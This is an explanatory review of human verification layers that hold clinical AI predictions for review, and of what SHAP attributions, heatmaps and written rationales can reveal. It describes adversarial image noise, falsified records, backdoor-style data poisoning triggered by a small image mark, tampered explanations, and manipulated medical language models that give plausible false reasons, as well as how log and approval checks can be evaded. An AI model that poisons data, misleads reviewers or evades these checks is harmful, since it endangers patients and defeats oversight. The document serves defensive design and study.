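# Human review of explanations before clinical AI predictions are acted on

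## What is a verification layer, and what is it meant to stop?

Hospitals use machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from past patient records, to estimate whether a patient will return soon after discharge, how long a stay will last, or whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A verification layer is a step at which a person, the reviewer, must release, hold or escalate such a prediction before anyone acts on it. The reviewer may be a clinician or an administrator, meaning a staff member who does not treat patients but runs services, data, quality or the AI system, and who may lack clinical training. The reviewer sees both the prediction and an explanation, which is any account of what the model based the prediction on.

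The review step is meant to catch wrong predictions, whether they result from unintentional errors or from manipulation. Manipulation is a deliberate change to the data, model or display, meant to produce a wrong prediction or hide one. Evidence that reviewers catch ordinary errors does not establish that they catch manipulation, because they may still miss a fault designed to go unseen.

### One prediction, from record to action

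*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates a patient's risk of readmission within 30 days of discharge, tested on the hospital database MIMIC-IV (n = 415,231). A federal programme has charged American hospitals over $500 million in readmission penalties since 2012.

During the stay, nurses, laboratories and coders fill the electronic record. Near discharge, software pulls out the entries the model needs, such as diagnoses, test results and earlier admissions. The model returns a score, say 32%, and a second program computes the explanation. Without a verification layer, the score goes straight onto a worklist, and a discharge planner books a home visit for everyone above some threshold. With the layer, the score waits in a queue until a reviewer reads it with its explanation. A visit can be booked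 only if the reviewer releases the score, and the reviewer can instead hold it while someone checks the record or escalate it to a clinician.

Staff in roles close to the administrator's already work with predictions of this type. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a daily length-of-stay forecast used by nurse managers and discharge planners across a 48-hospital system, who need it a day ahead to arrange onward care and authorisations. The model accounted for roughly 40 to 60% of the variation in length of stay, depending on the patient group. Its forecasts will therefore often be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them, so a reviewer who held every surprising one would hold many.

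With a verification layer, the default is that nobody acts on a prediction until a person has reviewed its explanation. When the AI only offers advice, the clinician may follow it, ignore it or never open it. An audit after the fact can protect later patients, but it comes too late for the patient whose care has already been affected. Checks on training data or on a new model before launch do not examine individual predictions.

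The closest published term to "verification layer" is "output moderation", which *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) defines as clinicians reviewing and adjusting predictions before anyone uses them in a decision. That review began with 3,466 records on human involvement in healthcare AI and found only 15 studies that met its criteria for involvement after deployment. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on autonomous diagnostic systems in sub-Saharan Africa, calls for a pathway by which a patient or clinician can request human review before clinical action. That pathway lets a prediction take effect unless someone objects, whereas a verification layer requires someone to approve it first.

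### What an administrator can judge

Several useful checks need no medical knowledge. An administrator can see which system the data came from, whether expected fields are empty, whether the model version is the one the hospital approved, and whether one ward has suddenly produced twice its usual number of high-risk scores. A clinician needs to judge whether a potassium result fits the patient or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour.

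Missing data falls between the two. Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, point out that gaps in a record can carry information, since staff monitor sicker patients more often. The administrator can see that a blood test is absent, but only a clinician can tell whether anyone would have ordered it.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) comes closest to a published division of labour. In its scheme, several models run side by side and people investigate their disagreements. Data stewards watch for a hospital whose local model keeps diverging from the others, and record analysts look for coordinated patterns of entries. Radiologists examine cases where the current version of an imaging model departs from earlier versions, and clinicians investigate harmful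 recommendations. Abtahi describes the scheme as theoretical and unvalidated. Still, the non-clinical jobs all involve patterns across many cases, which suggests that an administrator who sees predictions one at a time will miss most of what administrators are good at spotting.

Administrators who staff a verification layer therefore need a working way to reach a clinician. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* likewise calls for clear escalation in clinical AI generally when a prediction is uncertain or potentially unsafe, with qualified health professionals keeping final responsibility.

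### Three forms of explanation

For predictions based on patient records, the most common form of explanation is a ranked list of attributions. An attribution is a number representing one input's share in the prediction. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reports that in heart surgery, such lists have ranked urine output during the operation, the need for transfusion and time on a ventilator among the main contributors to predicted death or kidney injury.

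Those lists came from SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a common method of computing attributions. It uses a rule from game theory to divide a profit fairly among partners according to what each contributed, as *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) describes in applying SHAP to one hospital's stroke data. In SHAP, the partners are the inputs, and the profit is the difference between this patient's score and the average score.

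A made-up example with two inputs shows the working. The average readmission score is 15% and this patient's is 32%. To hide an input from the model, the method swaps in values from a set of background patients and averages the results. Reveal the patient's past admissions first and the score rises from 15 to 25; add the kidney results and it reaches 32. In the opposite order, the kidney results lift it from 15 to 19 and the admissions from 19 to 32. Past admissions thus contributed 10 points in one order and 13 in the other, for an average of 11.5. The kidney results contributed 7 and 4, for an average of 5.5. Together that makes 17, exactly the gap between 15 and 32, because each order covers the whole distance. In general:

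score = average score + sum of all attributions

Some software calculates this sum on another scale, such as log-odds, so the figures on a reviewer's screen may not add up in percentage points. Real models also have far more inputs, and programs often estimate the attributions. *Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care* (2025) cut its background set from the entire dataset to 100 representative points to save computing time. Changing the background set changes the average and the attributions a reviewer sees. The attributions also sum correctly when an input is false, because a falsified laboratory value receives an attribution like any other input.

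For images, the explanation is usually a heatmap, a layer of colour over the parts of the picture that most influenced the prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one on the chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia. A yellow cloud covers the left lung cavity and fades to green and blue towards its edges.

A written rationale gives the reasons for a prediction in words, for example "high risk: three admissions since March and worsening kidney function, see discharge letter". *Holistic Artificial Intelligence in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* (2025) presents a system that writes such rationales for hospital predictions. Its developers checked whether the citations to the patient's documents were accurate and complete and whether the medical claims had support, and human annotators marked 50 explanations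 per task. Rationales for predicted deaths consistently scored lower than those for a specific finding such as fluid around the lung. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* proposes using a language model to turn SHAP values into plain prose, with the text tied to the verified values because language models can write false statements that read well.

How much a reviewer can learn from any of these explanations depends on whether it is faithful and stable. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed. It is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly or when someone runs the method again. An explanation can be both faithful and stable even when the prediction is wrong.

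### What someone might change

An attacker can add faint noise to a medical image that makes a model misread it, even though the image looks the same to a person. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues did this to three models they had built, for eye disease, collapsed lung and skin cancer. The collapsed-lung model was right on 94.9% of clean X-rays. After changes made with full access to the model, it was right on none, and its average confidence rose from 96.1% to 100%, so a reviewer can't treat high confidence as reassurance. Changes prepared on a separate copy of the model still cut its accuracy to 15.1%.

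Other changes alter what the image shows. *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018) concerns software that adds signs of cancer to a breast X-ray or removes them. The model may then read the altered image correctly, and a faithful heatmap will highlight an added tumour, but the image no longer matches the patient.

Values in a record are easier to alter. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020* describes a visit at which a patient received only a tetanus booster, but the visit was coded as including back pain, which the patient denied having. No AI was involved, but a model that later processes such a record would treat the back pain as real. Finlayson and colleagues add a subtler possibility, in which someone selects billing codes that are each truthful but together bring an unusually high payment, so no single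 entry would look wrong.

Data poisoning is manipulation of the examples a model is trained on. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) used it to train a chest X-ray model to report a chosen disease whenever a tiny black mark appeared in the image. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the poisoned model scored 0.85 on clean images, matching an unpoisoned model, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning. On marked images, it scored up to 1.00 at giving the attacker's chosen answer.

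The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is not well settled. Abtahi, drawing on 41 earlier studies, estimates 100 to 500 regardless of the size of the training set, and gives a hypothetical example of 250 poisoned images among a million. Nwadike and colleagues marked 40% of their training images, so their result is not evidence that a few hundred would be enough.

Finally, someone can tamper with the explanation. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* notes that heatmap-like displays are open to attack. A language model's rationale can be wrong along with its answer. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, manipulated models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease. The study warns that such models can give plausible reasons for wrong conclusions, making the errors hard for non-experts to detect.

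*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, found that 41.1% of the research dealt with diagnosis from images and about 2% with disease risk prediction. An administrator would most likely be asked to release risk scores computed from records, but the best-studied attacks are on image diagnosis, which administrators are least equipped to review.

### Who would do it

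Fraud is the motive with a documented history. Chang and colleagues cite a US Justice Department action against 193 defendants, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over schemes with $1.6 billion in actual losses. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who received 22 years in prison after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. A less conspicuous form of fraud is upcoding, which means recording a diagnosis that pays more than the true one. *Data mining application to healthcare fraud detection* notes that wrong codes in public hospitals are more likely to be coders' mistakes, while those in private hospitals may be entered for profit. The same false entry can therefore be manipulation in one hospital and a mistake in another, but a reviewer only has to recognize that it is wrong.

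None of these cases required anyone to deceive a clinical model. The step from billing fraud to manipulated predictions is a projection, and the better sources present it as one. Finlayson and colleagues describe a dermatologist who adds noise to borderline images so that an insurer's model approves surgery, and an insurer who alters eye scans to avoid paying for operations, and they label both examples hypothetical. Chang and colleagues suggest that patients might falsify data to escape a stigmatising diagnosis or move up a surgical waiting list. Abtahi's list of goals includes sabotaging an institution, damaging a competitor and harming a particular population, and he describes his scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents". AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* reports an extortion scenario in which criminals mix fake scans into a hospital's archive and sell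 the key that identifies the real ones.

### The case for the layer, and what it depends on

Proponents start with the knowledge that people have and models lack. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that clinicians can validate, refine or override a recommendation based on context and the particular patient. They also report that people and AI together outperform either alone. Theirs is a narrative review with no pooled figures, and its claim concerns general clinical performance, not manipulation. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* argues on principle that no autonomous system should produce a final and unreviewable clinical outcome, however well it performs.

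Nwadike and colleagues make the argument that addresses manipulation directly. When they added the mark to an example X-ray, the heatmap moved from the centre of the lungs towards the breastbone, where the mark was. They reason that a radiologist who saw the heatmap highlighting the breastbone could question the prediction. The idea is sensible, but they could compare the clean and marked versions of the same image, while a reviewer would have only one. They also did not show the heatmaps to radiologists.

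Their example shows that any verification layer works only if the fault is visible in what the reviewer sees and the reviewer notices it. The detection rate, the share of manipulated or wrong cases that the reviewer flags, is roughly the share with a visible fault multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer notices. If 60 in 100 manipulated cases leave a visible trace and reviewers notice half of those, the detection rate is 30%. More attentive reviewers could raise it to at most 60%, apart from lucky guesses.

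Reviewers may miss a fault even when it leaves a clear trace in the explanation, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A hospital can measure how often its reviewers catch faults by placing seeded cases, which contain known faults, in the review queue. It also has to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases that reviewers flag, because a reviewer who flags every case catches every fault but brings the service to a stop.

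## Where in the pipeline can a person stop a bad prediction?

A hospital can have a person step in at five points between training data and patient care. Someone can check training data before a model learns from it, approve each new version of the model, check a patient's data on entry, hold the prediction at a gate for review before anyone acts on it, or review a sample of cases afterwards. Only the gate is a verification layer, but the other points matter because a reviewer at the gate can't recognise some manipulation.

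In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight in general along similar lines. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report works in real time on one patient. A developer who notices a model's performance drifting across many patients and retrains it prevents future harm. A compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. The framework is a proposal and covers both ordinary errors and manipulation.

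### Before any patient receives a score

A reviewer who approves training data sees batches of past records or images, the labels a model will learn from and, if the hospital keeps track, who contributed them. There is no prediction or explanation to review yet. Data poisoning can happen at this stage, and Abtahi assumes it takes no special computer access. A radiology technician, records clerk or research coordinator could add false examples during routine work. The reviewer often has weeks or months before the next retraining, and the new model has not yet harmed anyone.

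Ordinary quality checks look for wrong labels and technical faults, and Abtahi argues that carefully made poisoned examples pass them. A reviewer's chance of seeing such an example depends heavily on where the check happens. In one of Abtahi's illustrations, fifty hospitals pool their data, and one of them contributes 20,000 samples, of which 250 are poisoned. If all contribute equally, the poisoned samples make up 0.025% of the pool but 1.25% of that hospital's batch. Someone who opens 100 random samples has about a 2% chance of seeing at least one poisoned sample if they draw from the pool, and about a 72% chance if they draw from the hospital's batch. A data steward at the contributing hospital is therefore far more likely to see a poisoned sample than anyone downstream, but must still recognise it as false.

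In one of Abtahi's scenarios, a steward who inspects records one at a time would find nothing wrong. Recruited people book real appointments over 12 to 18 months and tell scripted medical histories, which documentation software copies into the record. The visits take place and the bills are accurate. Only a comparison across patients could reveal the repeated phrasing. Abtahi has low confidence in this scenario and knows of no precedent.

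A reviewer deciding whether to approve a model version sees its test results. Overall accuracy is a poor basis for approval, as the poisoned X-ray model of Nwadike and colleagues showed. Results broken down by patient group and comparisons with older versions are more likely to reveal poisoning. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) adds a period of silent deployment, in which the software runs without changing care and records how often its proposals differ from clinicians' decisions. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a design for software that checks AI-proposed actions in hospitals, requires a replay of stored cases whenever the rules change. The replay lists the actions that the new rules newly allow and those they newly block.

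An administrator can do part of this work, such as confirming that the installed file is the version the hospital approved. Reviewers usually have weeks, and a new version harms no patients before launch. However, a wrong approval affects every later patient. Abtahi estimates that a fault from a vendor could reach 50 to 200 institutions at once.

### Once there is a patient

When a patient's data enters the system, the reviewer sees the inputs but no score yet. Comparing the inputs with the system they came from can reveal false laboratory values, wrong codes and swapped images. Software can do much of this checking. In Xu and colleagues' design, it checks that inputs are complete, in the right format, within range and from a known source, and it can block a CT scan made with scanner settings the model wasn't validated on. Such checks would catch an impossible potassium value but miss a false,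 plausible one or an image with noise too faint to see. The time available for review ranges from seconds in an emergency to hours on a ward. The prediction has done no harm yet, but a false entry may already have misled clinicians who read the record directly.

A reviewer who checks a prediction before anyone acts on it sees the score, the explanation and as much of the record as the screen shows. Manipulation can appear as a contradiction, such as a code for back pain in a record that otherwise never mentions pain, or a rationale that quotes a letter nobody wrote. The reviewer may have minutes or a day to decide. Because nobody has acted on the prediction yet, the only harm so far is any caused by the delay.

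Someone could also change an action after the reviewer has approved it. Wu and colleagues guard against this with a hash, a short value that software computes from data and that changes if the data changes. The approval covers the hash of one exact action, and the software carries out only an action with that hash.

Sampling cases after action lets the reviewer see many of them together, along with outcomes that nobody could have known beforehand. ClinGuard keeps a running total of small departures from a hospital unit's usual pattern, so one odd day has little effect but a persistent shift eventually sets off an alarm. In that design, a pattern across cases can limit what the AI may do next, but only a signal from an individual case, such as a failed delivery, can stop an action already under way. By the time a reviewer samples the cases, those patients have already had whatever care the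 predictions led to.

Abtahi estimates that staff would take 3 to 6 months to notice a manipulated operating-room scheduler, 6 to 12 months for a poisoned pneumonia model, and 3 to 5 years for manipulated organ allocation, where there are few patients and outcomes come late. He adds that many hospitals avoid large-scale searches for anomalies across identifiable records because they fear breaching privacy law, although the law can permit such searches under formal protocols.

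The table lists the five positions against the main kinds of manipulation. Its entries are based on what a person can see at each position, not on measured detection rates.

| Position | Altered image or record | Data poisoning | Tampered explanation or display | Improper release by an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission of training data | Visible only if the altered item is in the training batch | Possible, with the best odds at the contributing hospital | No explanation exists yet | No release exists yet |
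| Approval of a model version | Not visible | Possible with tests by patient group and against older versions | Possible if testers compare the screen with the model's stored output | Not visible |
| Entry of a patient's data | Possible if it conflicts with the source system; faint image noise stays hidden | Not visible | No explanation exists yet | No release exists yet |
| Gate before action | Possible if it contradicts the rest of the record | One prediction may look wrong; the poisoning stays hidden | Possible if it contradicts the record or the score | Possible if a second person must approve |
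| Sampling after action | Possible through outcomes or repeated entries | Possible as a pattern, after harm | Possible if someone recomputes explanations from stored inputs | Possible if the log is intact |

### Why one case cannot expose poisoned training data

Poisoning changes what the model has learned, so its wrong answers take the same form as its right ones. Abtahi makes this point about models that pass standard validation, and it applies more strongly to a reviewer who has only one case to judge from.

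Suppose a sound model misses 10 in 100 pneumonias, while a poisoned one misses 30 in 100 among women over 70. A reviewer checking a prediction before anyone acts on it spots one miss in such a patient. This is weak evidence of poisoning, because both models produce misses. If the chance of poisoning was 1 in 1,000 beforehand, it is now about 3 in 1,000. Over 100 women in this group with pneumonia, a sound model would miss about 10 and rarely more than 16, so 30 misses would be clearly abnormal.

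Abtahi notes that targeted errors can resemble known inequalities in care and that models drift as medical practice changes, so even 30 misses would not prove that anyone had tampered with the data. His scheme therefore compares several models to find unusual patterns in their disagreements. Radiologists disagree on roughly 3 to 5% of cases, so one disagreement is weak evidence. A sudden rise in disagreements within one patient group, a cluster in time or a concentration around one decision would justify an investigation.

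Human review of individual decisions is the primary defence in only one of his eight attack scenarios, the allocation of intensive-care beds and ventilators in a crisis, and a secondary defence in one other, the operating-room scheduler. For the rest, he relies mainly on measures such as audits of training data, records of where models came from and analysis of patterns over time. All eight scenarios are based on laboratory studies and assumptions about workflows rather than events in hospitals, and the detection times are expert estimates.

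Human review can still protect a patient from a poisoned model, because a clinician who disagrees with a score can hold it without knowing why it is wrong. But the clinician will probably record the problem as an ordinary error, and the poisoning will be discovered only if someone reviews the reasons for holds together. Xu and colleagues provide for this by letting repeated overrides trigger an alert or cause the model to be restricted or suspended.

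### Every prediction or selected ones

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of software agents outside medicine, describes three common arrangements: a person approves every consequential action beforehand, a person reviews actions afterward, or the system runs automatically and stops only when a risk signal appears. The third saves the most staff time, which matters given the number of predictions a hospital handles. But it gives attackers a reason to target the rule that selects predictions for review, because no one reviews a manipulated prediction that triggers no risk signal.

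Model confidence is a poor guide to which predictions need review, because a model can be confident and wrong, as the attacked X-ray model of Finlayson and colleagues was. A rule that selects only high-risk predictions misses falsely low scores. In the readmission example, the reviewer can hold a home visit triggered by a score above the threshold, but a falsely low score triggers no visit and never reaches the reviewer. Adding a random sample of low scores to the queue would give the reviewer some chance of finding such cases.

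The consequences of acting on a prediction are a better basis for choosing which ones a person reviews. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) gives the example of AI-recommended changes to high-risk drugs. The software sends no order or pharmacy message until a clinician approves the change in writing. If a drug's effective dose is close to a harmful one, a second clinician must review the change independently and co-sign. ClinGuard likewise keeps high-risk orders as drafts until an authorised clinician signs them, and it requires more certainty for irreversible actions than for administrative drafts.

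### Before or after seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can form a judgement before the prediction appears or start from the prediction and look for faults. A reviewer who judges first has an independent answer to compare with the model's, which should reduce automation bias. This approach takes longer and suits clinicians better than administrators. An administrator with no clinical training can't estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, but could record whether the data looks complete and current before the score appears.

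In the drug example, the clinician reads the system's inputs and reasoning, then checks the laboratory values against standard references. This is quicker, but the AI's account determines where the clinician looks first. A second clinician adds most if neither sees the other's conclusion until both have finished. Silent deployment collects independent judgements with less effort, because clinicians decide without seeing the AI's proposal and the software compares the two afterwards. This works before launch or during a later trial period, but not for predictions already in use.

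### If nobody reviews in time

A queue needs a rule for predictions that nobody has reviewed by the deadline. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026), which concerns business software, has the strictest rule. A risky action stays pending, even through a system restart, until a person confirms it. Under that rule, a prediction that hospital staff forgot to review would never take effect. Xu and colleagues instead want a predefined fallback for timeouts and unavailable components.

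Predictions held for review also need a limit on how long they stay valid. If new kidney results arrive while a score is waiting, the score may no longer fit the patient, so the software should recompute it before the reviewer can release it. Where manipulation is a concern, automatic release at the review deadline is the riskiest rule, because anyone able to flood the queue could get a prediction released without review by waiting.

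The right fallback depends on how much harm a delay could cause. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can worsen within hours. Holding an alert in an administrator's queue delays care, and the administrator lacks the clinical knowledge to assess it. Gaube and colleagues warn about this kind of arrangement, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no power to do so. The alert should go straight to the clinician at the bedside, who examines the patient before ordering treatment and so acts as the reviewer. Software checks can still run first. In bench tests of ClinGuard, they added about a tenth of a second to a process that took around 25 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the language model.

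Discharge planning allows more time for review. The length-of-stay forecasts described earlier have to reach staff a day ahead, so an administrator could check the data in the morning and pass doubtful cases to a clinician by the afternoon. If nobody reviews a forecast, the discharge planner can work without it, as planners did before the hospital had the model. But late placement in a nursing facility keeps a patient in a hospital bed, so Wu and colleagues track each referral as sent, received, under review, and accepted or declined, and escalate those that approach a deadline.

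Bed allocation usually leaves time for review, as discharge planning does, but in a crisis it becomes urgent, like sepsis. In a crisis scenario, Abtahi assumes that manipulation would do the most damage when staff are too busy to audit the system, and that poor outcomes would be mistaken for the result of hard choices. A hospital that relies on slow review for bed allocation therefore needs a separate procedure for crises, with a named clinician who can override the model.

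### Clinical Harness and EviGen: who does the verifying?

Clinical Harness, Xu and colleagues' design, divides the work between software and clinicians. Its first layer checks inputs, enforces fixed clinical limits and requires a clinician to confirm high-risk decisions. A register specifies what each AI function may do and for which patients. Another layer moves the case from step to step and handles timeouts and conflicting outputs. The last layer keeps the log and monitors performance.

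In the worked example, which concerns osteoporosis, a model estimates bone density from a routine CT scan, other functions assess fracture risk, and another proposes treatment. A clinician must confirm, change or reject the proposal before treatment begins, which makes this step a full verification layer. Xu and colleagues present the example's nine AI functions as a specification and report no data, code or test, so the paper offers no evidence that the reviewer would catch an ordinary error or a manipulation.

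*EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explains predictions from years of patient notes, using software to verify each explanation before a clinician reads it. One model finds the passages and diagnosis codes that best predict an outcome, calculates the risk and gives each item an attribution. A language model then writes a rationale that gives an exact quotation and a source reference for every factor. Software confirms that the quotations exist in the record, and a smaller language model scores each step of the reasoning and flags doubtful steps for the clinician. The paper doesn't describe any mechanism that holds the prediction until someone has read the flags.

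Unlike Clinical Harness, EviGen has been through several tests, all of them about ordinary prediction quality or planted errors. On the 0.5-to-1 scale described earlier, it scored 0.871 for death within a year of discharge, 0.730 for autism and 0.704 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Li and colleagues also ran 22 automated checks on each rationale's quotations and reasoning, and between 26.7% and 68.3% of rationales passed all 22, depending on the task and the language model. Li and colleagues describe the passing rationales as faithful, but the checks compare a rationale with the record and with its own quotations, so they don't establish that it describes what the model computed.

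The step-checking model scored 0.978 at separating sound steps from steps in which another language model had planted faults. Some of these faults changed an attribution or moved a citation to the wrong document, much as someone tampering with an explanation might. But the checker had trained on the same types of fault, and no attacker was trying to evade it. The checker did less well on rationales without planted faults. Li and colleagues generated ten rationales per patient for 300 patients and had a language model judge the reasoning. The rationale that the checker ranked lowest passed 42% of the time, compared with an average of 54% for the other nine.

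Seven medical students compared EviGen's rationales with two simpler formats, and six preferred EviGen. They could not see the patient records and had to assume that the predictions and quotations were correct, so the pilot did not test whether they could detect errors. Li and colleagues state that they have not tested whether the flags improve human review. Better flags would still not catch a falsified note, because EviGen can quote it exactly and the quotation will pass the check.

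ClinGuard's bench test comes closer to testing a gate, though again one run by software. Wu and colleagues planted procedural faults in proposed actions, such as an invented policy number or a task falsely marked as complete. The software caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic patient records and 87.4% of 500 in records from MIMIC-IV. The team derived the faults from the software's own rules, so the figures show that the checks work as designed, but not how many natural errors or deliberate attacks the software would catch. No proposed action reached approval during the tests, partly because required forms were missing from the data, so the results do not show how smoothly sound cases would pass.

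### Protecting the log from the people who run the system

An administrator of the AI system may be able to change a threshold, replace a model version or release a prediction, and then edit the record of it. Holzinger, Malle and colleagues (2017), in *Towards the Augmented Pathologist*, argue that most designs trust the system and its administrators too readily. They want designers to treat both as major adversaries who might alter data to cover up a wrong algorithm or faulty inputs. A log that permanently preserves what a reviewer saw at the time also protects honest reviewers, because nobody can later change the evidence and shift the blame.

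A common safeguard is to chain the log entries with hashes. Suppose entry 51 records that a reviewer released a score of 32% at 14:05, and entry 52 contains the hash of entry 51. If someone later changes "released" to "held", the hash of entry 51 will no longer match the copy in entry 52. To hide the edit, that person would have to recompute entry 52 and every entry after it.

Someone with full control of the system can rewrite the log's hash chain, cut off its end, or replace the program that checks it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add three protections. The hospital regularly sends the latest hash to an outside witness, keeps the log on storage that allows no overwriting, and gives its oversight body a read-only copy. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash from the one the witness holds. Entries made since the last hash was sent have less protection, so the hospital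 should send hashes often. In their test, verifying a chain of 100,000 entries took 656 milliseconds.

These measures protect an entry only after someone has made it, so if an administrator releases a manipulated prediction, the log will preserve the release but not prevent it. Prevention depends on dividing powers between people. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points to two controls in a security catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, one on separation of duties and one on protecting audit records from unauthorised change or deletion. In a verification layer, the person who releases predictions should not also be able to change the model, the rule that selects cases for review, or the log. A small hospital may not have enough staff for that, which makes the outside witness more important.

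Wu and colleagues also watch for too much agreement between the AI that proposes actions and the software that checks them. An approval rate of 100%, with no recent change to the rules, triggers an investigation. A hospital could apply the same alarm to its human reviewers. The alarm would not distinguish an insider who releases manipulated predictions from a tired colleague who approves everything, but either would justify reviewing the cases again.

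## What can an explanation reveal about manipulation?

An explanation shows how a model got from its inputs to its score, so it can expose manipulation only if the manipulation visibly changed that process. Noise that misleads an image model often does this by making the model rely on parts of the picture that normally matter little. A falsified laboratory result usually does not, because the model processes it like any other result.

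### A false blood result with a sound explanation

The following model is invented. It predicts readmission from three inputs: earlier admissions, days in hospital and haemoglobin. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in blood, and it is low in anaemia. The model works in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% risk, negative numbers mean a lower risk and positive numbers mean a higher one.

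log-odds = −0.1 + 0.5 × admissions + 0.1 × days − 0.2 × haemoglobin

The average patient has 1 earlier admission, stays 5 days and has a haemoglobin of 12 grams per decilitre (g/dL). These values give log-odds of −1.5, or a risk of 18%. The hospital arranges follow-up for anyone whose risk is 50% or higher.

In the earlier SHAP example, an input's share depended on whether the software revealed it first or second. Here the order makes no difference, because revealing an input always replaces the average value with the patient's own and always moves the log-odds by the same amount. For a linear model like this one, with inputs that vary independently:

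attribution = weight × (patient's value − average value)

A hypothetical patient has 3 earlier admissions, a 9-day stay and a haemoglobin of 9. Someone changes the haemoglobin to 13 before the record reaches the model.

| | Weight | Average | True value | Attribution | Value in falsified record | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier admissions | +0.5 | 1 | 3 | +1.0 | 3 | +1.0 |
| Days in hospital | +0.1 | 5 | 9 | +0.4 | 9 | +0.4 |
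| Haemoglobin | −0.2 | 12 | 9 | +0.6 | 13 | −0.2 |
| Log-odds (−1.5 plus attributions) | | | | 0.5 | | −0.3 |
| Risk | | | | 62% | | 43% |

The patient drops below the threshold and gets no follow-up. Yet the explanation is faithful, since it gives exactly what the model computed and the attributions sum correctly. It is also plausible, because a slightly better-than-average blood count should lower the risk a little. The fault is visible only in the laboratory's own record, which still has the 9.

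The ranked list even draws attention away from the false entry. Haemoglobin is the second most important factor in the true record but the last in the falsified one, so a reviewer who checks only the top two factors against their sources will miss it. Searching for unusual attributions wouldn't help either, because haemoglobin's attribution in the falsified record (−0.2) is closer to zero than in the true one (+0.6). The attacker also doesn't need to enter a suspicious value, since any haemoglobin above 11.5 would have brought this patient's risk below 50%.

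The list is more helpful when a false value pushes the score up. Suppose a patient is average in every respect, with a predicted risk of 18%, and someone changes the recorded number of earlier admissions from 1 to 5. That entry gets an attribution of +2.0, which raises the predicted risk to 62%, and it appears at the top of the list as the only reason for the rise. A reviewer who checks only the top item will therefore check the false entry. Explanations of this kind help more against falsely high scores than against records altered to make sick patients look average.

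Data poisoning would leave a different clue in the explanation. Suppose poisoned training data had given haemoglobin a weight of 0 in the model but left the average score unchanged. The patient's true record would then produce a risk of 47.5%, again just below the threshold, and the explanation would show an attribution of 0 beside a haemoglobin of 9. A clinician might wonder why clear anaemia had no effect on the prediction, though an administrator probably wouldn't. Even the clinician could not tell a poisoned model from one that had learned no link between anaemia and readmission from untampered data.

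### When altered data leaves a trace

Some manipulation disturbs the attributions. In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed (2021) expected a model to give unusual weight to the parts of an input that an attacker had changed. They trained one model to predict death from intensive-care records, another to predict high blood pressure from examination and clinical test records, and a third to find an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. When they altered the inputs to mislead the models, accuracy fell from 81% to 43% on the intensive-care records, from 73% to 44% on the examination and test records, and from 82% to 0% on the X-rays.

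Their simpler detectors learned from the SHAP values of both genuine and altered cases. A hospital would rarely have examples of the attack it is about to face, so the anomaly-detection version matters more. It works in four steps:

1. Software computes the SHAP values for a large set of genuine cases.
2. A second program, called an autoencoder, learns to compress each set of values into a short code and rebuild the original values from it. It trains only on genuine cases, so it becomes good at rebuilding the patterns that are common in them.
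3. When a new case arrives, the autoencoder compresses and rebuilds its SHAP values, and the software measures the error. If attributions of +1.0, +0.4 and +0.6 come back as +0.9, +0.5 and +0.6, the mean squared error is below 0.01. An unfamiliar pattern comes back badly distorted, with a much larger error.
4. A classifier decides whether the error is large enough to label the case as altered.

The fourth step still needs some altered cases, because the classifier has to learn to tell them from unaltered ones. But Watson and Al Moubayed could train the system on one kind of altered X-ray and test it on another, which is closer to a hospital's situation. The table gives the share of cases that each type of detector classified correctly. For comparison, it includes an older method that looks for unusual values inside the model instead of using explanations.

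| Detector | Intensive-care records | Examination and test records | X-rays, familiar alteration | X-rays, unfamiliar alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on SHAP values of genuine and altered cases | 77% | 81% | 99–100% | 46–65% |
| Anomaly detection on SHAP values, better version | 66% | 53% | 85–88% | 86–88% |
| Older method without explanations | 67% | 67% | 83–84% | 66–72% |

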